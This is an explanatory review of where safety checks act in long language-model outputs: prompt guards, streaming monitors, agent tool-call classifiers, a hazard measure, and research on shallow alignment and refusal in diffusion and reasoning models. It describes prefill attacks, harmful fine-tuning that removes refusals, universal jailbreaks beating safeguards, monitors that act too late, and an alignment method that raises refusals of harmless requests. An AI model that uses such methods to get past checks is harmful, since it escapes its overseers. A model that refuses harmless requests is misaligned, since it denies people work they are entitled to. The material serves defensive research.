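# Where safety checks act in a long AI output, and why their position matters

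## The points at which a safety check can act

A safety check is any mechanism that can stop a system built on a large language model from producing harmful text or taking a harmful action. Some checks are trained into the model itself, making it likely to decline certain requests in its own words. Others are separate programs that read the user's prompt, the model's answer or an AI agent's actions, and can block what they read. Companies that run large models combine the two. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a notice ahead of the release of GPT-6 Astra, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection after the event.

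One of these mechanisms may act before the model has written anything, and another only after an agent has worked for hours. The central question is whether a check at one position protects the positions after it, or whether an answer can still go wrong later, with no further check to stop it, even if the request passed screening and the answer began harmlessly.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. The gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the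 earlier ones, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities.

The model helps or declines through the particular tokens it writes, because this procedure has no separate stage for settling the whole answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an opening that declines or complies makes the model likely to continue the same way. Depth is the number of tokens the model has already written in the current answer.

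A conversation also reaches the model as one long run of tokens. Hidden markers show where each message, or turn, begins and who wrote it. The assistant header is the group of marker tokens that tells a chat model to begin its turn. For example, the sample prompt that OpenAI prints with its formatting software for gpt-oss ends with this header, right after the user's question about the weather. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the model's internal state at these header tokens carries a strong signal of whether the content is harmful.

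Many current models also write a reasoning trace for their own use before the final answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the smaller gpt-oss model averaged more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, so the text a user reads may start far into the output. OpenAI also tells developers to remove old traces from later turns, so any reservation the model wrote in a trace is no longer in its input when the user replies.

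Finally, a tool call is a message from the model that the surrounding software carries out as an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The software adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing. A model working in this loop is called an agent. Each call with its result is a step, and the full sequence of steps on a task is a trajectory. Deleting a harmful paragraph before anyone reads it prevents the harm, but once a command has run, its effects remain even if the message that contained it is deleted.

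### Refusal and intervention

A refusal is the model's own decision to decline, expressed in ordinary text. An intervention is a stop, block or escalation imposed by a system outside the model's answer. The industry's vocabulary blurs the two. *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, covers three cases: the model declines in standard text, a classifier cuts the answer off mid-stream, or the input fails a validation check and comes back with an error code. Only the first is a refusal in the strict sense, but the software also labels the second a "refusal", although the model may have been complying when the classifier cut it off.

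The distinction matters for reading any published number. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal training, with the production safeguards switched off. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity attacks in a fixed set and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. Those figures describe trained refusal alone, and a user of the product would meet further checks. (OpenAI's attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so the gap between the two overstates the general improvement.)

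### One request, from prompt to log

Safety checks run on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so an ordinary request can show where they act. Suppose an administrator asks an assistant why a company server keeps crashing.

A guard model, a separate model that judges whether content is unsafe, can screen the prompt before the main model writes anything. Some designs don't need a separate model. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that reads the internal states of the model it protects, so it can classify the query by the time that model has finished reading it. If the guard blocks the query at this point, the user receives no harmful output. But the guard has only the query to go on, and a server's administrator could ask about a crash in the same words as the person who caused it.

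If the prompt passes, the next safeguard is the model's refusal, which usually begins in its first tokens. The usual explanation is shallow alignment, in which safety training changes the model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of an answer.

An outside monitor can intervene while the answer is still appearing, a practice known as streaming moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced one such arrangement for the two larger models of that family. Probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, look for patterns suggesting that harmful content is coming. When they find one, the system pauses the stream to the user while a second check examines the content, then resumes or ends the stream. Researchers disagree about how much text a monitor should judge at once. *PGuard* produces a score at every token, whereas *SentGuard* (2026) argues that single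 tokens carry too little meaning for stable verdicts and releases text one cleared sentence at a time.

A check at the end of the answer can assess the complete text against the prompt. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) calls this "full detection" and treats it as the prevailing practice. The drawback is that the system must either hold back the whole answer until the check finishes, which keeps the administrator waiting, or show the text first and only be able to withdraw it after someone may have read it.

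The administrator now replies, "Go ahead and fix it." With this new turn, the entire earlier conversation becomes input again, and a guard can read it as a whole. The moderator in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) does this before each assistant turn and returns an alert level of 0 or 1, with a short warning if the level is 1. Earlier stops also affect later turns. Anthropic instructs developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a stop, or to clear the history, because otherwise further stops will follow. In this narrow case, a check does protect later positions, though it will also block an innocent follow-up.

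The last point at which a check can prevent a tool call's effects is just before the call runs, such as when an agent fixing a server proposes a command that deletes old files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the replacement, a classifier that reviews every tool call for dangers such as mass deletion of files or theft of sensitive data. The classifier lets a call run unless it is risky, in which case the agent has to find another way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that this is now the standard setting on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. InfoQ (2026) reports that the system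 also inspects files and web pages returned by a tool before they enter the model's context, and attaches a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions.

Some monitors check an agent's actions without holding them for approval. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the agent's reasoning and actions as the agent works, and can pause or end the conversation. This avoids delaying the agent, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. Whether the monitor can intervene also depends on how a developer connects to the model. Under OpenAI's published rules for developers, it can stop a request only if the system can recognise that the request continues an earlier conversation. Otherwise it only sends alerts, and one older interface has no such monitoring.

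The last place a check can act is the log. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and in some cases to a human reviewer, and may then restrict or ban them. This review comes too late to stop the output that prompted it, but it can catch a user who spreads a harmful project over many sessions, each permissible on its own. The earlier checks are not positioned to detect this pattern.

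### The basic measures

Nearly all the outside checks compare a score with a threshold and fire when the score reaches it. A false positive is a harmless case that the check stops, and a miss is a harmful case that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives. The threshold can differ from one point to another. *PGuard*, for example, sets separate thresholds for queries and answers.

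Recall is the share of harmful cases that a check catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), the larger version of a guard called StreamGuard reaches an F1 of 88.2 on prompts and 81.9 on answers still in progress. The two scores come from different test material, so the gap only suggests that unfinished text is harder to judge, as one would expect.

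The share of real traffic that a system stops is a better measure of the burden on ordinary users than F1 on a benchmark, because those users rarely make harmful requests and mostly notice false positives. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), built at Anthropic, stops 0.05% of real traffic, or one in 2,000. The rate of wrongful stops can be no higher than that.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack obtains the harmful result. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works across many requests without redesign. When testing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found and measured the share of tasks the model solved on a cybersecurity benchmark. The attack success rate was 83.0% with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the safeguards on, and 0% after further repairs. The 0% result applies only to that jailbreak. The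 UK AI Security Institute, which had inside access to the monitor's reasoning, found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing of the same safeguards, often within hours.

### Hazard

None of these measures describes how checks perform in sequence. For that the useful quantity is the hazard, a term from survival statistics:

h(t) = P(check fires at position t, given that it has not fired before)

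A position may be a token, a sentence, a turn or a step. Let h(k) be the chance that a check stops a harmful case at position k, given that the case got past all earlier positions. The chance that the case gets past positions 1 to n is then the product (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)), and the chance that a check stops it at one of those positions is 1 minus that product.

In an invented example, checks at the prompt, the middle of the answer and its end have hazards of 50%, 20% and 10%. Out of 100 harmful requests, the first check stops 50. The second stops 20% of the remaining 50, which is 10, and the third stops 10% of the remaining 40, which is 4. Together the checks stop 64 requests and let 36 through (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36). The table also shows the same three hazards in reverse order.

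| Position | Hazard, strongest check first | Stopped, out of 100 | Hazard, strongest check last | Stopped, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 50% | 50 | 10% | 10 |
| Middle of answer | 20% | 10 | 20% | 18 |
| End of answer | 10% | 4 | 50% | 36 |
| All positions | | 64 | | 64 |

The total stays at 64 stops, but with the strongest check last, 36 of them come after the answer is complete. If the system streams text straight to the screen, the reader has the full answer by then.

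The condition "given that it has not fired before" in the definition makes a large difference because two checks can miss the same cases. In the GPT-5.6 tests on biology, the monitoring system had a recall of 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on generated text and 94.8% overall. If the two checks failed independently, the overall recall would be 98.7%. In the cybersecurity tests, recall was 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on generated text. Independent failures would give an overall recall of 94.9%, but OpenAI measured 80.6%.

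These figures give a hazard for the check on generated text, assuming that all three describe the same cases and that "overall" counts a case caught by either check. In cybersecurity, the prompt check missed 25.1% of cases and the check on generated text added 5.7 percentage points, so its hazard was 5.7 / 25.1, or about 23%. The same calculation gives about 58% for biology. In cybersecurity, the check on generated text catches four in five cases when tested alone but fewer than one in four of those the prompt check missed, so the cases that get past one check tend to get past the other. OpenAI chose difficult and borderline examples for these tests, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary traffic, but they are reason enough not to multiply the miss rates of separate checks as if they were independent.

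The same condition complicates any finding that hazard falls with depth. The check may be weaker at later positions, or it may be just as strong but apply only to hard cases, because the easy ones were stopped at the start. Counting where refusals occur in ordinary answers cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers therefore use the prefill test, in which the model continues from a partial answer written for it, so that both easy and hard cases reach the depth under study.

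## Why refusals cluster at the start of an answer

When a chat model declines a harmful request, it nearly always does so in its opening words. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) reported these rates in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and introduced the term "shallow alignment". They argue that once training has changed the opening, the rest of the refusal follows.

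Newer models also have stock openings for refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the first token "I" as a stand-in for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and also uses "As" for Qwen3. These tokens begin the large majority of refusals to questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, and almost none of the answers that comply.

Such counts don't measure the hazard at later positions, so Qi and colleagues looked at what models do once an answer has begun with a refusal or with compliance.

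### What a few opening words can do

Qi and colleagues first compared a base model with an aligned one. A base model has learned to predict text from a large corpus but has not been trained to follow or decline instructions. An aligned model is the same model after that further training. They tested both on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was harmful. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, compared with 0% for the aligned version. The researchers then wrote the first words of a refusal into the base model's answer and let it continue.

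| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The last of these openings reduced Llama-2-7B's harmful answers from about 226 to about 7, even though the model had received no safety training. This is probably because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to comply, and the base model has learned this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut, raising the probability of a few opening words and relying on patterns the model has already learned for the rest.

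The experiment shows only that this shortcut would work. To test whether real safety training relies on it, Qi and colleagues measured how much aligned models differ from their base versions at each position in an answer.

### Comparing two models token by token

The measure they used is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to express how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the aligned model gives each possible next token v the probability P(v), and the base model gives it Q(v), then

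D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. Take an invented case with only two possible tokens. If the aligned model gives "I" 90% and "Sure" 10%, and the base model gives the reverse, the divergence is about 1.76 (using natural logarithms). If the aligned model splits 60 to 40 and the base model 50 to 50, it is about 0.02.

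To compare the models beyond the opening, Qi and colleagues had both continue the same harmful answers, which they obtained for all 330 instructions from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. At each position k, they gave both models the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, then averaged the divergence between the models' next-token predictions across the instructions. At position 1, this average measures how differently the models would begin an answer, and by position 30 it measures how differently they would continue after 29 tokens of another model's harmful text.

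For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. Consistent with this, the share of harmful continuations from the aligned models in the prefill test rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as Qi and colleagues lengthened the harmful beginning. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, found the same upward trend on 100 instructions from another benchmark.

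Qi and colleagues also studied how further training can undo safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens, as one would expect if safety training had mostly affected those tokens.

These measurements have an obvious weakness because the harmful text came from a different model and may look unlike anything the aligned model would write. A more recent paper, *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), reaches a similar result with a different method, in which an aligned model influences the token choices of a less safe one as it writes. On Llama-3.1-8B, guidance over the first three steps raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 30.4% to 92.7%, while guidance beyond the sixth step added only about 3.9 percentage points across two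 such sets. The full method also raised refusals on XSTest, a test of excessive caution, from 5.6% to 40.0%. A push towards refusal in the opening seems to carry through the answer whether or not the request warranted refusal.

### Why training rarely reaches later tokens

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the examples models learn from. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers written by people, and nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded or penalized for them. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one. Neither method gives the model practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues also showed that training on examples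 with late refusals can extend the effect of safety training further into the answer.

This explains why a model learns little about harmful answers already in progress, but not why it learns so little from the later tokens of a refusal, since fine-tuning uses the whole refusal, often hundreds of tokens long. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose that the later tokens are too predictable. Training adjusts a model's parameters by following the gradient, which measures how the error on each token would change if the parameters changed slightly. When the model already predicts a token with near-certainty, there is little error to correct. The rest of a refusal is fairly easy to guess after "I cannot help with", so most of the correction should fall on the words that start it.

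Lyu and colleagues turn this into a bound. They assume that beyond some position t_c the base model is almost certain of every next token in the training answers, with

p(next token | request, answer so far) > 1 − ε

for a small number ε. A language model gives each vocabulary token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Let A be the matrix that records how much each probability moves when each score moves. The argument then takes three steps:

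1. The squared size of A is at most 1 − p², where p is the probability of the expected token. Since p exceeds 1 − ε, this is less than 2ε.
2. If C is a cap on how fast the scores can change with the parameters, the gradient of the probabilities is less than C√(2ε).
3. The training error on a token is −log p, and differentiating it introduces a division by p. The gradient from each late token is therefore less than C√(2ε) / (1 − ε).

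The contribution of late tokens approaches zero as ε does. Lyu and colleagues extend this result from one update to many, for both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They conclude that the trained model's predictions at late positions remain close to the base model's.

How much this explains depends on how confident base models are about the next token. Lyu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at only around 0.5. They point out that this is still high for open-ended prose, where many wordings would do, and present the result as support for a "soft" version of the assumption.

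At that level the bound doesn't limit anything. The table compares the bound with a simpler quantity, the gradient of the error with respect to the expected token's score, which has size exactly 1 − p.

| Probability of the expected token | Bound, as a multiple of C | Gradient on that token's own score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

No set of next-token probabilities can produce a gradient larger than about 1.41 times C, so a ceiling of 2.00 excludes no possible value. The last column better reflects what the measurements support. A token with a probability of 0.5 still produces about half of the largest possible correction. An average of 0.5 may also combine many near-certain tokens with some that are hard to guess, and the model would keep learning from the hard ones at any depth. The data are consistent with the model learning less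 from later tokens than from early ones, but they fall far short of showing that it learns almost nothing from later tokens.

The theorem also caps the size of each update in inverse proportion to the number of updates, so it covers only training that moves the parameters a limited total distance. Predictability plausibly contributes to shallow alignment, probably along with the lack of late refusals in the training data.

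*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gave an earlier explanation that is also based on gradients. It argues that early tokens receive stronger signals because fewer steps of computation precede them, and because they influence every later prediction and so receive gradients from many terms of the loss. If so, any training on sequences would favour early positions, whatever the text. Lyu and colleagues' explanation depends on the text being predictable, which makes it easier to test, since late tokens to which the model gives low probability should still produce large gradients.

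This account also implies that a good opening offers limited protection, because the tendency to continue in the same vein applies to harmful text as well. After a harmful passage in the middle of a refusal, two aligned models continued without any stock refusal phrase more than 75% of the time.

### Evidence that alignment goes deeper

Whether alignment is shallow depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how far training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop was 3.3 under standard DPO and 9.0 under a staged version, so even the standard method had an effect well past the opening. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout the output.

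Experiments that disable refusal inside the model also suggest that safety training affects more than the opening of an answer. If it affected only the opening, a model without its refusal mechanism should be as harmful as one that never had safety training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compared how far harmful output could fall before general ability suffered. With refusal disabled, fully aligned versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo produced far fewer harmful answers without explicitly declining. Mistral-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, either answered harmfully or lost much of its general ability. Besides changing how the aligned models begin their answers, alignment had apparently changed how they represent harmful content, which a comparison based only on refusals would miss.

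### Refusals in seven newer models

Much of the evidence for shallow alignment comes from models of the Llama-2 generation. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds more recent evidence from seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three sizes of Gemma 4. The paper addresses a problem with temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. High temperatures make text more varied but also make refusals less reliable. Under the paper's method, the model first writes by always picking the most probable token, and the system checks after each token whether the text still matches a list of known refusal openings. If it does not, the system discards those tokens and starts again at the high temperature.

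On average, this check added between 1.4 and 3.1 tokens for a request that the model went on to answer. At a temperature of 2.0, it raised the share of surviving refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The check covers only the opening of an answer, so it could hardly do so well if refusals often began later.

The decision to refuse seems to form even before the model starts writing its answer. For each of seven models, Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.992 to 0.996. They used the same 500 prompts to choose each classifier's settings and to score it, so these figures may be slightly too high.

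Half of those prompts were labelled harmful and half harmless, but the internal state must carry information beyond that label. On 2,000 further prompts from the same source, Howard and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 737 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 58 of the 1,000 harmless ones. A perfect detector of the harmful label would therefore predict this model's refusals with an AUROC of only about 0.85, against 0.996 for the classifier. Some of the extra information could be a finer sense of how harmful each request is. *Any-Depth Alignment* likewise found that the assistant header carries a strong signal of harmfulness.

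The words of the refusal form later in the computation. In Qwen2.5-7B, which processes each token through 28 successive blocks, "sorry" first became the leading candidate at block 22 or 23. Howard and colleagues caution that this shows where the wording appears, but not where the refusal is determined.

#### The refusals that began another way

The refusals that the opening-based detector missed are the best available evidence on late refusals. Across the seven models, it missed 715 of 8,512 refusals in at least one run. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, labelled how each of these 715 answers began, and a human author settled their disagreements.

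| How the missed refusal began | Number | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection, such as describing the assistant's purpose | 263 | 37% |
| Pushback, such as calling the request illegal | 188 | 26% |
| Explicit refusal in words outside the list | 181 | 25% |
| Compliance, followed by an explicit refusal | 31 | 4.3% |
| Compliance, with no explicit refusal | 29 | 4.1% |
| Different opening when the model ran again | 23 | 3.2% |

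So most of the misses were early refusals in unusual words. The 31 that started by complying make up 0.36% of all refusals, and 30 of them came from Llama-3.1-8B and the two smaller Gemma models. In 29 cases the model only offered to help before it declined, and in the other two it supplied part of what the user wanted. The refusal began a median of 22 tokens into the answer, and within 64 tokens in all but one case.

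Raising the temperature changed how Qwen2.5-7B worded its refusals much more than whether it refused. On harmful prompts that the model refused when it wrote without randomness, 72.5% of its answers began with a standard refusal phrase at a temperature of 1.0, but only 47.3% did at 2.0. Over the same range, the share of coherent answers that failed to refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Nearly all of the answers that lost the standard phrase were still refusals, in less familiar language. If safety depended on a few particular tokens, as a strict reading of shallow alignment holds, we would expect more failures. The model's tendency to refuse seems to act on whatever opening it produces.

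In these tests, answers stopped at 128 tokens, so a model that refused later would have counted as compliant, and 0.36% is best read as a minimum. All seven models ran without reasoning. The largest has 27 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger systems most people use.

### Answers of thousands of tokens

Nobody appears to have directly measured where refusals begin in answers of thousands of tokens. Xie and colleagues cite a finding that the first refusal token typically appears within the first 20 tokens, but that finding describes refusals in general and does not follow long answers to their end. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) averages a KL divergence over the first 512 positions, which is unusually far, but a divergence shows only that two predictions differ. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) lengthens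 the input to 100,000 tokens and more, but does not show what happens late in a long output.

The gap matters because a report or a large program may reach its dangerous part only after many harmless pages, and the prompt may give little sign that it will. The prefill results provide little evidence about this case, since those tests start with a plainly harmful request and text that is harmful from its first words. To measure how models handle it, researchers would need long tasks in which the harmful part begins at a known point, and would have to record how soon after that point each model stopped.

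### Models that do not write from left to right

An ordinary language model generates the first tokens of its answer first, so studying such a model alone can't show whether refusals depend on where tokens appear in the text or on the order in which the model fixes them. Diffusion language models separate position from order. They start with an answer made up entirely of blanks, predict a token for every blank at once, fix some of those predictions, and repeat. Each round is a denoising step, and a word in the middle of the answer may be fixed before the first word. *A2D* (2025), which presents a method for training these models to refuse at any position and step, acknowledges that research on their safety is still limited.

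Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. When the aligned versions refused, "sorry" and "can't" appeared as leading candidates mostly within the first 8% of denoising steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions. Without intervention, then, diffusion models also refuse early, both in the denoising process and in the text.

To separate the effect of position from that of generation order, Wang and colleagues fixed a short phrase in the answer before the first denoising step and varied its position. The phrase therefore always came first in generation order. They placed a refusal in a base model's answers in one version of the experiment, and an expression of agreement in an aligned model's answers in the other. Answers were 128 tokens long, and a guard model judged whether each was unsafe.

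| Position of the phrase in the answer | LLaDA base, refusal phrase | Dream base, refusal phrase | LLaDA aligned, agreement phrase | Dream aligned, agreement phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 86.3% | 66.5% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 10.9% | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| 25% | 35.1% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 48.6% | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| 75% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 29.7% | 5.1% |

The order in which LLaDA fixes tokens clearly matters, because fixing a refusal phrase first, three-quarters of the way through the answer, halved the base model's rate of unsafe answers. Position matters too, since the same phrase had a much larger effect at the beginning, and for Dream a late phrase had only a small effect. Some of that difference may come from how much room is left for harmful text. A refusal phrase at 75% leaves 96 tokens before it that can still hold harmful text, while an agreement phrase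 there leaves little room for harmful text after it. The guard model judged the whole answer in each case, so the table probably overstates how much influence a phrase loses when it is placed later.

Wang and colleagues also varied the order directly. At a chosen denoising step, they fixed "sorry" or "can't" in place if either was the leading candidate at some position. Doing this in the earliest steps made base models safer, but the benefit faded after about step 8. Timing may not fully explain the fading, because the intervention did nothing when neither word was the leading candidate, and that may have happened more often in later steps.

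Their most telling result is that in 98% of unsafe answers from the aligned LLaDA, a refusal word was the leading candidate at some step in at least one of the tracked positions, but the model fixed one in place in only 4.1% of them. It fixed a refusal word in 98% of safe answers. Dream showed the same contrast, fixing one in 2% of unsafe answers and 100% of safe ones. In the unsafe answers, other words displaced the beginnings of a refusal before they became part of the text. This can't happen in an ordinary model, because it fixes each token as soon as it chooses it.

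However, an ordinary left-to-right model can put something before its decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains one to assess the user's intent first, then write a token that records its decision, and only then answer. The trained model's divergence from the untrained version is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and fades afterwards, so training no longer has its largest effect on the first tokens of the output. Given this and the diffusion results, the point where a model commits to a decision is a better guide than the token count to where it is likely to refuse. In models that reason before they answer, that point can lie anywhere in the reasoning trace, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) searches for it sentence by sentence.

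## Where reasoning models decide to refuse

A chat model that answers immediately can commit to a refusal only between the prompt and the first words of its answer. A reasoning model writes a trace there, so it could commit at any of three points. It may commit as the trace begins, in which case the rest of the trace follows from a decision already made. It may commit partway through the trace, while working through the request. Or it may remain undecided until it moves from the trace to the final answer, when it can still abandon a refusal it had been heading toward.

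Where a check is useful depends on when the model decides whether to refuse. If it decides at the start, a probe could detect the decision before the model has written anything. If the decision stays open until the end, a reasoning trace full of objections gives little assurance that the model will refuse.

### Fixing the trace

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tested the first possibility, that the outcome is settled before the trace begins. If it is, the outcome should not depend on which trace the model writes. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks, then added 500 borderline ones for this test because some models refused so much of the original set. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate traces and then five separate answers from each trace, making up to 25 answers per prompt.

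A grader model, which saw the prompt and the answer but not the trace, gave each answer a StrongREJECT score:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is 1 if the model declined and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0, and a detailed, persuasive harmful answer scores close to 1. The researchers computed the standard deviation of the scores across all answers to a prompt, and again across only the answers that shared a trace.

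| Model | Mean score | Spread, all answers to a prompt | Spread, trace fixed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Some of this drop is an artefact of splitting the answers into small groups. Suppose that five traces have five answers each, and that 24 of the 25 answers are refusals and one complies fully. The spread across all 25 is 0.20. Within traces, the spread is 0 for four traces and 0.40 for the fifth, an average of 0.08. The spread has fallen by more than half, even though a single stray answer is no evidence that its trace mattered.

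Individual prompts provide firmer evidence. R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered one request about fraud ten times from each of five of its traces. It refused every time from three of the traces and complied fully every time from the other two. Chance would almost never produce such a clean split, so the trace does affect the outcome on prompts like this one. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compatibly found that the same model's refusals depend on both the text of the trace and the model's internal state.

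The test is less informative for prompts where the spread was low from the start. A model that refuses in all 25 answers may have decided to refuse before the trace began, or it may have reached that decision through reasoning all five times.

### Cutting the trace sentence by sentence

To find where in the trace the outcome is determined, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled 32 prompts for each of two models, choosing from prompts on which the model's traces led to different outcomes but answers from the same trace agreed. They cut each trace after its first sentence, its second, and so on, and had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times from each cut.

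In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread fell sharply near the beginning and stayed low. On many prompts, the first sentence alone seemed to determine the outcome. In gpt-oss-20b, the spread declined gradually throughout the trace.

Training may explain the contrast. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a distilled model, which learned to reason by imitating about 800,000 samples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning, including rewards for reasoning correctly about written safety policies. The researchers suggest that imitation may teach a model to produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully work as deliberation.

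But the two models also differ in size, and they were tested on different requests, because each model's set contains only prompts on which that model wavered. The examples listed for the distilled model include plainly criminal requests, while those for gpt-oss-20b are closer to borderline, such as a persuasive post on a contested social question. Models may take longer to decide on borderline requests.

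The researchers then compared opening sentences of nearly identical meaning by having R1-Distill-Llama-8B continue each one 15 times. On the fraud request, the mean score was 0.00 after an opening that described the request as another person's question and 0.98 after one that took it up as the model's own problem. However, several openings of the second kind gave mixed results. When R1-Distill-Qwen-7B continued from the same two sentences, the scores were 0.13 and 1.00. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1, so they may have inherited the association from it, though nobody tested DeepSeek-R1 itself.

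The opening of a model's response is partly random, so on these contested prompts, whether a user gets a refusal or a harmful answer can depend on which first sentence the model generates.

### What the first token already carries

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that refusal can largely be predicted even earlier, at the first token of the trace. They studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b, using 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. For each model, they trained a probe on the internal state at that token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance.

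The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply at the last few positions, just before the model began to write. This agrees with the earlier findings about the assistant header. In a similar result outside refusal, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict with high confidence a model's decision to call a tool, sometimes before it had produced any reasoning.

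Ri and colleagues also cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and sampled eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers that refuse. The measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly, and it would average 0.875 if each answer were decided by a coin flip. Disagreement was below 0.2 for all four models at the first cut, roughly what a 95-to-5 split would give, and fell further at later cuts.

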